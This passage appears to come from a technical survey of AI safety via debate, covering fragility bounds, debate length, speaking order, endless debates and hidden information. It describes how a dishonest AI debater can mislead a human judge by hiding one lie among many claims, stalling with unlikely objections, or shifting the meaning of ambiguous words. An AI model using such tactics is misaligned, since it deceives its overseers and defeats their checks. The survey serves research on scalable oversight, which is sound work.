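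A liar could still win 63 of those 64 debates, so the judge has to run many of them. This works because an honest Alice who knows the answers never loses, so a single loss exposes a false claim. After 191 debates, a liar has at least a 95% chance of having lost at least once. The number of debates needed rises quickly with depth, and ten levels would take about a million debates per lie caught.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

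The restriction on fragile arguments limits their fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive set, because reversing them leaves only 49 in favour.

Now give each sensitive set *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more. The weights of all the sets that contain any given sub-claim may add up to at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this limit:

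maximise Σ *w*(*B*) over all sensitive sets *B*, subject to *w*(*B*) ≥ 0 for every *B*, and Σ *w*(*B*) over the sets containing *i* ≤ 1 for every sub-claim *i*.

The total is large when many small sensitive sets barely overlap, which gives a liar many places to hide errors. It is small when every sensitive set is large, because large sets have to share sub-claims.

This is a linear program, so it has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. The dual gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of zero or more and minimizes the total weight, subject to the weights in every sensitive set adding up to at least 1. Bob solves the dual and picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

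If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so the sub-claims she has lied about form a sensitive set with a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, because Alice would already have lost if it exceeded the protocol's limit. Bob therefore picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and picks one at all *d* levels with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

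For 66 papers out of 99, the best weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 and zero for the rest. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9, and this total approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

| What Alice claims about 99 sub-claims | Fewest lies if her conclusion is false | Bob's chance of picking one | Fractional block sensitivity | Debates per lie caught, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
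| All 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 are true, and a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 59 |
| 55 are true, and a majority is enough | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all must be | 1 | 1% | 99 | 970,299 |

The first and last rows contain the same 99 answers. Only the rule for combining them differs, so a designer can't judge how fragile an argument is from how confident Alice is in its parts.

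With a limit of 4, Alice can win with the first two cases but not the others, even if 55 papers do support her. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this restriction is natural because people should distrust an argument that depends on every one of many uncertain human judgments. Scientists already apply a similar test when they combine studies, by leaving out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. The 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper shows that its stability condition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, so both protocols accept the same arguments.

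### A limit on every protocol of this kind

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. Suppose an honest Bob and the judge work together as one checker. The checker can see Alice's whole tree of sub-claims and discuss it with her, but can learn human judgments only by asking for them, *m* times in total. If every step of the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, then changing some set of human answers would reverse the correct verdict, but the checker has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of asking for any answer in that set. It would therefore usually miss the change.

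To be right at least 90% of the time either way, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^*d* questions. With three levels, that is 52 questions when ρ = 4, and more than 776,000 when there are 99 sub-claims at each level that must all be true. In doubly-efficient debate, a human answers only one question, but the limit still applies because Bob first has to work through the whole tree by predicting human judgments, and those predictions count as questions.

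The proof treats human judgment as a black box and assumes that the answer to one question at the bottom of the tree reveals nothing about the others. Interactive proofs about ordinary computer programs can do far better because they use the program's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like code, but some weaker assumption about it might help. A protocol might also use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol mostly ignores. Barnes's hope depends on a similar ability, since debaters who understand a proof don't need to check its steps at random.

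Excluding fragile arguments may make a second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. They prove that a judge can check a single AI system if its result would stay the same when a small share ε of the human answers changed. In one version, the judge must ask a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that this condition also implies low fractional block sensitivity. However, the single-system method requires a complete description of the computation at the start, while a debater can invent sub-claims as the debate proceeds.

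### One strategy for every opponent, or one for each

In the 2026 protocol, Bob has one strategy that works against every dishonest Alice, provided that the judge repeats the debate often enough. Bob solves the linear program and picks at random. The other protocol guarantees only that Bob has a working strategy against each dishonest Alice, and that strategy may depend on which Alice he faces. The 2026 guarantee also holds for each question separately, not just on average.

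In prover-estimator debate, for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her, but which Bob may depend on her strategy. The proof builds Bob by correcting his estimates against one particular Alice, so her strategy has to be fixed first. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best reply. Only Bob needs the advantage of replying to a fixed strategy, because an honest Alice with a stable argument has one strategy that works against every Bob.

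Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy in their protocol. The term normally means a strategy that does at least as well as any other against every opponent, which is more than they prove. If Bob knew which paper Alice was lying about, he would do better to pick it than to choose at random. Choosing at random guarantees him at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance of winning against any opponent.

The two kinds of guarantee coincide under Zermelo's theorem, where Bob can use any plan, including an enormous table that lists the right reply in every position. If he can use only plans that he can carry out in a reasonable time, he may have a feasible reply to each of Alice's plans but no single feasible plan that beats all of them.

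A player can have a winning strategy that is too hard to compute, as a game about factoring shows. Alice names a whole number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) points out that Bob has a winning strategy according to conventional game theory, since every number has prime factors. In practice, Alice should win by naming a large number, if factoring is as hard as most experts believe.

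Now suppose that each player is a program that must finish within an hour. If Alice always names the same number, such as RSA-2048, she loses to a Bob with its factors stored in memory. But if factoring is hard, no Bob can factor every number that Alice might name. So neither player has a plan that always wins, and the game is no longer determined.

Instead of setting a deadline, Fortnow and Santhanam propose reducing a player's payoff by a small percentage for each step of computation. Under a natural assumption about those percentages, they prove that the game has an equilibrium in which Alice wins exactly when there is a quick way to generate numbers that are hard to factor on average. The winner therefore depends on how hard factoring is, which doesn't appear in the game tree.

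### Which questions have stable arguments

Neither protocol is much use unless the questions people care about have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't settled whether most do. Barnes ruled out any argument in which errors can build up, including proofs that need every step to be correct. Excluding these arguments matters less for mathematics that a computer can check than for long informal arguments in other fields.

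The restriction is most likely to work for claims that rest on many separate observations, such as a drug's average effect across dozens of trials. For software, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that Alice could provide so many tests that the code would probably be correct even if Bob doubted any one of them. That might work for a claim that a program usually gives the right output. It seems less likely to work for a claim that the program has no security holes, because a single hole would make the claim false.

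Even a well-supported argument usually has a weak point, and UK AISI expects most computations to contain at least one unstable step. For instance, a debater might first say what a vague question means, then offer plenty of evidence about that version of it. If the interpretation is wrong, none of the evidence helps. The prover-estimator theorems assume that everyone already knows how such steps should go, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

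Designers can sometimes add stability. The method in the prover-estimator paper replaces each human judgment with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence, a technique John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The pieces have to be independent, and the protocol can't check that they are. If a judge wrongly assumes independence, the method can make a false conclusion look secure, which threatens safety as well as usefulness. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* calculates that if the errors in every pair of pieces have a correlation of 0.01, even a billion pieces are worth no more than 100 independent ones.

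Redundancy alone isn't enough either. Irving noted that any problem can be rewritten with algebra so that it has plenty of independent evidence, but the honest debater also has to know the answers to the new sub-claims, and it might not.

The human debates that first revealed obfuscated arguments don't settle how common stable arguments are. Barnes thought the honest debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Pfau suggested testing AI debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof, and a dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

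## How long the debate has to be

The protocols described so far all end after a fixed number of statements or rounds. Backward induction needs such a limit because it starts from debates that have already ended. But the limit can end a debate before the honest debater has finished refuting a lie. In the eight-leaf debate, Alice won by hearing Bob's reply and then repeating it. If the debate ended one statement earlier, she couldn't make that closing statement, and her strategy would no longer work. One of the two would still win under best play, but it might be Bob.

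### Revealing one fact at a time

Kovařík and Carey study the effect of length in a deliberately simple game called feature debate. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1 and depends on some of the features. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N* features. A random draw decides who goes first.

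The judge knows how likely each possible world is, updates correctly on each revealed feature, and then estimates the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins, and the payoff is the difference between the two distances. The model leaves out lies about features, because the judge can check one feature per debate and a debater caught lying would lose.

Kovařík and Carey prove two results about length:

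- If the answer depends on at most *N* features, a debate of *N* rounds is truth-promoting, meaning that best play always gives the correct answer.
- If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world. For some questions it averages ½ across all worlds.

The first result holds because each debater makes *N* statements, which is enough to reveal everything relevant even if the opponent wastes its own turns. The opponent can't take back what the judge has already seen.

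Suppose the question is whether ten features are all true. Each is equally likely to be true or false, and in fact all ten are true. The debate has three rounds. The honest debater reveals three of the ten, and the opponent reveals three irrelevant features. Seven relevant features remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that all ten are true at (½)⁷, or 1/128. Debaters who foresee this will both answer 1/128, although the correct answer is 1.

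The judge's estimate would be ½ after nine rounds and 1 after ten. To make a single missing round cause the full error of 1, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and ask whether every relevant feature is exactly 1. An unseen feature has zero probability of being exactly 1, so the judge's estimate stays at 0 until the last feature is revealed.

The debater arguing for "yes" always needs ten statements to prove it, but the debater arguing for "no" would need only one if any of the ten features were false.

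A judge who followed Christiano's rule for undisputed claims would find this debate easy. The opponent could have won immediately by revealing a false feature but spent three turns on irrelevant ones, which strongly suggests that there was no false feature to reveal. The judge in feature debate doesn't draw that conclusion, because in the model the judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them.

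### Answers that stay uncertain until the end

Neither debater has the easier task when the question is whether an odd number of the ten features are true, which computer scientists call parity or exclusive-or. If each feature is equally likely to be true or false, a single unseen feature leaves the judge at exactly ½, because it could still flip the answer. Unless one debater can reveal all ten features, the best answer for both is ½, which is always off by ½ because the correct answer is either 0 or 1.

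The judge can also swing between confidence in the right answer and confidence in the wrong one. Suppose the judge thinks each of ten features has only a 1% chance of being true, but all ten are true. Before the debate, the judge sees a 9% chance that the number of true features is odd. One revealed feature raises that to 92%, a second lowers it to 7%, and a third raises it to 93%. Each time, the judge expects the remaining features to be false, so whoever spoke last seems to be right.

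Irving and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that debate isn't working. By the last statement, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. Developers can measure this by asking judges their opinion at several points in the debate.

Much of the difficulty arises because the debaters can state only raw facts. If they could make larger claims, Alice could state the parity of each half of the list and let Bob dispute one half, as in the debate about primes. With 1,024 features, repeating this step takes ten rounds and leaves the judge one feature to check, while a feature debate would need 1,024 rounds to guarantee the right answer. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims, and rules that hold debaters to them, critical to debate's success.

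Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a debate in which each statement is a single bit never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds if the judge reads at most ℓ bits. That is about a million rounds when ℓ is 20. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never read, because the honest debater can imagine an arbitrary reply from the opponent and continue from there.

Larger claims shorten the transcript but can make each step harder to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a human judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. The PSPACE theorem still holds for such a judge, but they suspect that real people with this limit would make more mistakes.

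### Stalling

A dishonest debater can also use up the honest debater's turns. Suppose the debate is about a drug trial, and the dishonest debater points out that the lead researcher once retracted a paper. That takes one statement, but the honest debater may need three to explain that the publisher printed the wrong version, that the researcher asked for the retraction, and that the corrected paper reached the same conclusion.

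Kovařík and Carey build this into feature debate by adding unlikely problems with equally unlikely fixes. Each problem exists only if a certain feature is exactly 1, which has a probability of zero, so it doesn't affect the judge's estimate until someone mentions it. Once the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero and stays there until the honest debater reveals every part of the fix.

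If the original question depends on ten features and there are 20 such problems, each with a three-part fix, the answer depends on 10 + 20 + 60 = 90 features. Ten rounds would be enough without the problems. With them, the dishonest debater can raise ten problems in ten rounds, and the honest debater would need 30 statements to answer them. Adding a few rounds may not help, because the dishonest debater gets the extra turns too. Ninety rounds are certain to be enough, because there are only 20 problems to raise.

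### The advantage of speaking last

The other debater cannot reply to a problem raised in the final statement of a debate. In feature debate, a debater therefore never does worse by speaking second than by speaking first, and often does better.

Suppose that under best play the judge's final estimate is 0.8 when the debater arguing for a higher number speaks last, and 0.2 when the debater arguing for a lower number does. Kovařík and Carey show that if the speaking order is random, every answer from 0.2 to 0.8 is optimal. If one debater says 0.2 and the other says 0.8, whoever speaks last wins by 0.6. The correct number must be at least 0.3 away from one end of that range, so best play can produce an error of at least 0.3.

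This is why a large change in payoffs after swapping the speaking order is a warning sign. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for it. Randomizing the order easily removes the unfairness, but it doesn't narrow the range, so the error stays the same.

The test can show that a debate is too short, but not that it is long enough. In the three-round debate about whether ten features are all true, the judge ends at a probability of 1/128 whoever speaks first, so the debate passes even though its result is almost as wrong as possible. The parity question with even odds also passes.

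In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the honest program won more often when it moved second, but the size of this advantage depended on whether the liar had to name a digit before the game started.

| Pixels revealed | Liar commits to a digit | Honest program moves first and wins | Honest program moves second and wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
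| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |

If the liar did not have to commit to a digit, it could wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels happened to fit. Requiring a commitment removed most of the advantage of moving second, and the honest program won far more games. It did better with four pixels and a commitment than with six pixels and no commitment, so a commitment rule may help the honest program more than two extra turns would.

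Some experiments with language models have found an advantage for the debater who goes first, and others for the debater who goes second. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) attribute the second debater's advantage in turn-by-turn debates to an extra chance to attack and a final statement that the first debater has no turn to answer.

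*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the opposite with debaters who wrote their arguments simultaneously. Three open-weight models judged the same debates in both orders and favoured whichever argument they read first. Gemma was right 77.0% of the time before the debates. Afterwards, it was right 94.8% of the time when the correct side came first and 29.3% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show this effect.

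Neither side had the last word in those debates, so the gap must come from how the judges read them. Showing a judge both orders can correct for that, but not for the effect of actually speaking last, because the second debater's statements respond to the first's and would make no sense in the reverse order.

The detective debates that Liu and colleagues ran can't show whether speaking order affects human judges. The side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two of the four stories and always spoke second in the other two, so any difference between the two orders could come from the stories themselves.

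Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies besides simultaneous statements. The judge could compare two debates in which the debaters swap places, though this would double the reading. The judge could also give one side a few points in advance, as Go players do to make up for the first player's advantage, but it isn't obvious how to get such fine-grained scores from people.

### When a short debate comes close

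The last-mover advantage disappears when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are. Kovařík and Carey measure belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability for a claim to the probability against it. A value of 0 means even odds, 1 means about 73%, and 3 means about 95%. Each independent argument adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so both debaters should use their strongest arguments, and the order doesn't affect the total.

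The judge can sometimes stop such a debate early. Suppose Alice leads by 3 after six rounds of a ten-round debate, and Bob's latest argument was worth 0.5. If he is using his strongest arguments first, his remaining four can be worth at most 2 in total, so he can't catch up.

Even here, a short debate can give the wrong answer. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, Alice has three arguments that each raise the log-odds of her claim by 1, and Bob has 100 that each lower them by 0.1. After hearing every argument, the judge would put the log-odds at −7, or about a 0.1% chance that the claim is true. After three rounds, though, Alice has added 3 and Bob has subtracted only 0.3, so the judge gives her claim a 94% chance. Bob needs 30 rounds to bring the judge back to even odds. A time limit therefore favours the side whose evidence comes in a few large pieces, which could be a problem when one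 side has three striking anecdotes and the other has a hundred small studies.

Short debates do better when the importance of the features falls off quickly. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature. The first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. If the answer can vary by at most *L*, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is about 3% of *L* after 25 rounds and 0.1% after 100, even if there are infinitely many features.

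Experiments with AI judges have given mixed results on whether extra turns help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested code and logic problems and found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained the debaters, a deliberately weakened judge did better with an answer and a critique than with an answer alone, and better still when the first debater could reply to the critique. That reply almost made up for the judge's weakness. Extra turns plausibly matter most on the questions debate is meant for, which are those the judge can't solve alone.

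### Whether the lies run out first

Feature debate has a finite supply of distractions, but an argument in ordinary language might never run out of replies. Demski raised this possibility in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, which assumes that every bad argument, including a bad counterargument, has a "defeater", an explanation that convinces the judge the argument is bad. But a good argument may have a dishonest reply that convinces the judge until someone answers it.

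Under the usual scoring, a debater who has run out of honest replies will certainly lose if it concedes. If it lies instead, it can regain the lead until the next reply, and it can keep lying in the hope that time runs out while it is ahead. Demski put the chance of winning this way at about 50% and proposed a different scoring method to discourage it.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that the result depends on whether the dishonest replies run out before the debate ends:

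- If they always do, the honest debater gets the last effective word, and honesty is the only equilibrium.
- If most lines of argument end but some don't, honesty usually pays, though a dishonest strategy may sometimes do equally well.
- If every statement, honest or not, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. No scoring rule can then make honesty the only equilibrium.

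In the third case, backward induction still gives a winner, but the winner is whoever speaks last. A designer could therefore reverse the result by adding one statement, without changing the question or the judge.

Demski accepted the point in a later edit to the post, writing that if a dishonest player can argue forever, "we have bigger problems". Demski still preferred a weaker assumption than Shah's, that dishonest replies would be harder to find than honest ones, even if a sufficiently intelligent opponent could perhaps always find a convincing reply. Honesty would then depend on how training goes, because the game itself would no longer favour it.

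Shah also argued that the honest side wins if debates have no time limit. Suppose the honest debater has a finite tree of sub-claims that ends in claims the judge can check. The opponent must dispute a sub-claim or concede. Each dispute moves the debate one level down, so it eventually reaches the bottom, where the judge rules for the honest debater. With a limit of *N* levels, the same argument requires every question to have a tree no deeper than *N*, and Shah thought this was presumably false.

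Demski objected that the dishonest debater might not dispute any of the honest debater's claims. Asked for 2 + 2, it could say 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If challenged on 2 + 3, it could appeal to 2 + 4, and so on without end. If the honest debater asks which of the honest claims is wrong, the dishonest debater can reply that the mistake must be somewhere in a very large argument, and ask the same question back. The debate then follows the dishonest debater's infinite tree of arguments and never reaches the bottom of the honest one. Shah proposed making the debaters explore both trees in parallel, which only doubles the work.

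### Arguing that a question is too deep

Irving and colleagues don't expect debate to settle every question, so they want debaters to be able to admit ignorance. The judge should reward this admission, but only if the debater can defend the claim that ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could win any debate by saying that nobody knows the answer.

Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game under best play, and the debate can last 100 moves. Alice says the game will take too long to resolve. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was not too deep for the debate to resolve; otherwise, Alice has shown that it was.

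Irving and colleagues also illustrate this with small game trees. The first player wants a high number and the second a low one, and the question is whether best play gives 4 or less. In the first tree, the low player can always reach a 4 or a 2 within the two moves the debate allows. A few paths are longer, but they don't affect the answer, and a claim of ignorance would fail.

In the second tree, best play gives 5, but only a third move would show this. The high player moves to a position where the low player has two options. One ends the game at 10, which doesn't help the low player's case. The other leads deeper into the tree, where the debate runs out of moves. The high player can't prove that the answer is 5, but can prove that two moves are too few to show that it is 4 or less.

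The existence of long paths doesn't by itself justify ignorance. Irving and colleagues cite a construction of artificial Go games that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but professional games almost never last more than 400.

Some questions can't be settled by a debate of any length. In the exchange with Shah, Demski asked what Plato ate for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. Even if Plato ate fish, no argument could establish that. Shah replied that the honest answer is then that the available information can't settle the question. A debater can defend this answer by challenging the opponent to support a better one.

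A confident mistake is far more dangerous than an admission of ignorance. In feature debate, answering ½ to the parity question is close to admitting ignorance, but answering 1/128 for a claim that is certainly true is a confident mistake. The rules might have prevented this mistake if they had included a separate answer for "three rounds are too few".

Irving and colleagues think it is difficult to balance how often debaters admit ignorance. Developers will notice if debaters plead ignorance so often that debate becomes useless, but they may not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

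### Debates with no limit

Removing the limit would avoid cutting anyone off, but some debates might never end. A debate that never ends has no last statement, so it has no leaf and no verdict. The rules have to specify in advance who wins it.

The simplest rule gives every endless debate to the same side, say Bob. Alice can then win only in a finite number of moves. David Gale and F. M. Stewart proved that in every game of this kind with perfect information, one of the players has a winning strategy.

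Their proof works even if the debate has no last move. Suppose Alice can't force a win from the current position. If it is her turn, nothing she says leads to a position from which she can. If it is Bob's turn, he can make at least one statement that still leaves her unable to force a win, since otherwise she could already force one. Bob makes such a statement every time. Alice therefore never wins a finished debate, so either Bob wins when the debate ends or it goes on forever, which also counts as a win for him.

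The rule for deciding who wins an endless debate can determine whether the honest debater wins. If the side with an infinite argument wins, a debater who claims that 2 + 2 is 5 can win by never stopping. If the other side wins, the debater claiming 5 must eventually produce something the judge can check. The rule makes no difference if the honest debater has a finite argument tree and the opponent has to dispute part of it at every turn, because that debate always ends.

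More complicated rules could make the winner depend on the whole infinite transcript, for instance on which side was ahead infinitely often. In 1975 Donald Martin proved that one player still has a winning strategy in a very broad class of such games, known as Borel games. This isn't true under every rule, because the axiom of choice implies that there are infinitely long games of perfect information in which neither player has a winning strategy.

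## What is hidden, and from whom

The proofs for debates with and without a time limit all assume perfect information. Debaters can lack it in several ways, but a debate can also contain secrets and still have perfect information. The judge may be unable to see the facts, the debaters may hide moves or knowledge from each other, both debaters may be unaware of the judge's standards, and a debater may have aims that its overseers don't know about.

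### Facts the judge can't see

Suppose Alice and Bob both see how a coin landed, but the judge doesn't. The debate still has perfect information because the judge isn't a player, so backward induction works and one debater can force a win.

The same side can force a win whichever way the coin landed. The debaters can make the same statements in either case, and the judge, who has only those statements to go on, gives the same verdicts, so heads and tails produce identical game trees. With a fair coin, the winning answer is right half the time. Irving and colleagues say it is "impossible to usefully debate" a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin.

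The verdict can depend on the facts only if the facts change what the debaters can do. In the photograph game, a debater can reveal a green pixel only if the pixel is green, so different photographs produce different game trees. Irving and colleagues would use the same method when a question involves too much material for a person to examine, such as a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. Debaters would show the judge small pieces of the material, and the method works only if they can't fake those pieces. In many experiments, only the debaters see a text, and they can show the judge verified quotes from it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls this kind of gap in access to information an imperfect stand-in for a gap in ability.

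An honest debater may have evidence that it wants to keep secret. For example, a company might want to convince a partner that its AI system has designed a drug that passes every laboratory test, without revealing the molecule. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that this is impossible in general. Their proof uses a table of random results, with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. Anyone can order a test, but they have to name the molecule.

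A judge who reliably catches liars must test the company's molecule, and so learns what it is. If a judge would accept the claim without that test, a liar could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it had passed every test, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest company would. Only a test of that molecule could expose the lie, so the judge would believe the liar too.

A second debater doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters know the molecule, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the honest one knows it, the proof still applies. Chiesa and colleagues propose that the laboratory digitally sign each result. The company can then use cryptography to prove it holds signed passes for some molecule without revealing which one. The partner has to trust the laboratory, but the company can't forge the laboratory's signature.

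### Moves the debaters can't see

Debaters who move simultaneously don't have perfect information. In Matching Pennies, each choice loses to one of the opponent's choices, so neither player has a winning strategy and the game isn't determined.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives a weaker guarantee. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value *v*: one player has a randomized plan that earns at least *v* on average against any opponent, and the other has a randomized plan that limits the first player to at most *v* on average. In Matching Pennies, *v* is a 50% chance of winning, and both players achieve it by tossing their coins. Neither needs to predict the other, but each must keep the result of the toss secret until both have chosen.

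Suppose Bob is defending a false answer with two weak claims. He has room to support one of them with more evidence, and Alice has room to attack one. They write at the same time, and Alice's chances of winning are as follows:

| | Bob supports claim 1 | Bob supports claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice attacks claim 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Alice attacks claim 2 | 80% | 40% |

If Alice always attacks claim 2, Bob can limit her to a 40% chance of winning by supporting that claim. If she attacks claim 1 a third of the time and claim 2 otherwise, her chance is 60% whatever Bob does. Bob can keep her from doing better by tossing a fair coin to decide which claim to support. If they took turns, best play would give Alice 40% when she wrote first and 80% when Bob did. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous writing because it removes the advantage of replying, but warn that it may make the game noisier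 or harder to learn.

Backward induction still works if the debaters see each other's statements at the end of every round. We then find the value of each position by solving a small table like the one above instead of picking the largest or smallest number. Kovařík and Carey need only one such table, for the simultaneous answers at the start. They work out the value of the argument that would follow each pair of answers and enter those values in the table.

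They also analyse feature debate in which the same debater always speaks last. Suppose, as before, that the last speaker can move the judge's estimate as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.8. That debater gains most by giving an answer far from the opponent's, while the opponent wants the two answers to be close. The last speaker should therefore choose 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the opponent can answer 0.5.

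Backward induction fails when information hidden in one round stays hidden in later rounds. If Bob can't tell which of several positions he is in, he has to make the same choice in all of them. His best choice then depends on how likely each position is, which depends on how Alice plays, so nobody can solve one position without considering the others.

Similarly, when Alice hid one false claim among 100, Bob could read everything she wrote but couldn't tell which claim was false. Irving and colleagues note that limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. Chess players, for example, see the same board but not each other's thoughts. This wouldn't matter to players with unlimited computing power, because they could work out every line of play themselves.

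For real systems, Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally, from earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. Using two copies of one model may not be enough. A commenter on the 2019 research by Barnes and colleagues argued that two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each focus on their own and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share activations as well as weights, as two outputs of the same running model.

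### Questioning copies that can't confer

Cross-examination deliberately hides information from a debater. Barnes and colleagues introduced it because dishonest debaters kept changing what their words meant. In one debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, a debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone displaces more water once the air has gone, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The argument fails under either meaning, but the debater could defend whichever step the opponent attacked by choosing the meaning that made it true.

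Asking the debater to clarify an ambiguous claim doesn't reliably help, because by then the debater may know which meaning is more convenient. Under cross-examination, the opponent questions a copy of the debater that was saved just after it wrote the claim and doesn't know what happened later. The opponent can ask the copy several times whether the iceberg includes the air, without taking up any of the judge's time.

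- If the copies consistently say yes, the opponent attacks the claim that the iceberg displaces more water.
- If they consistently say no, the opponent attacks the claim that the tub overflows.
- If they disagree, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

A dishonest debater might refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues hope the opponent could then show the judge the evasive replies and stop the debater from relying on the claim later.

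The team hadn't tested the version for human debaters, in which a teammate stands in for the copy. One commenter worried that an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest teammates would answer differently.

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate handle computations that use more memory than the judge could read. In the proof of the PSPACE theorem, Alice writes out the computer's memory at the midpoint. If the memory is too large for that, she can only describe it loosely, and may later reinterpret the description. With cross-examination, Bob can ask separate copies of Alice about any single bit at any moment in the computation. If the copies answer consistently, Alice has in effect committed to a complete record that nobody has to write down, and Bob can find a faulty step in it.

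This expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. For a problem in NEXP, every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

But Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and a team loses if its members choose different moves. Teammates cannot coordinate in secret. If they always choose rock, the other team can predict it and choose paper. If each picks at random, they match only a third of the time, so they would do better to settle on one move. But then the other team would want to change its own move to beat theirs.

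Game theorists treat such a team as a single player with imperfect recall, who may have forgotten earlier moves when making the next one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes highly distributed agents this way. The minimax theorem gives no guarantee here, because it assumes that a player can toss one coin and base all later choices on the result. An honest debater needs such a coin less, since its copies can agree by telling the truth.

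### Which problems hidden moves let a debate decide

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied how hiding information changes the problems a debate can decide. In their model, two players with unlimited computing power argue for "yes" and "no" before a polynomial-time referee. The referee passes messages between them and controls what each one sees. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, summarizes the results:

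| What the players know | Problems the referee can decide |
|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE |
| Moves may be hidden, but both remember all they have seen | EXP |
| The "yes" side also forgets | NEXP |
| The "no" side also forgets | coNEXP |

EXP is the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and NEXP contains EXP. The class coNEXP is NEXP with "yes" and "no" answers exchanged.

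With perfect information, a computer can do backward induction one branch at a time and reuse its memory, which keeps the problem in PSPACE. Hidden moves connect the branches, so the usual method solves the whole exponentially large tree at once, which moves the problem to EXP.

Forgetting helps the referee further because a player who can't remember earlier questions can't adapt a lie to them. The player's strategy is like an exponentially long book of answers, and the referee can check a few pages against each other.

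According to Feigenbaum, the players must be able to randomize. The EXP result also requires only that the "yes" side win at least half the time when it is right and less than half when it is wrong, so the referee can be barely better than a coin toss. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian later required a clear gap, with the "yes" side winning at least two thirds of the time when it is right and at most one third when it is wrong. Under that requirement, the referee can still decide EXP with many rounds, but only PSPACE with one.

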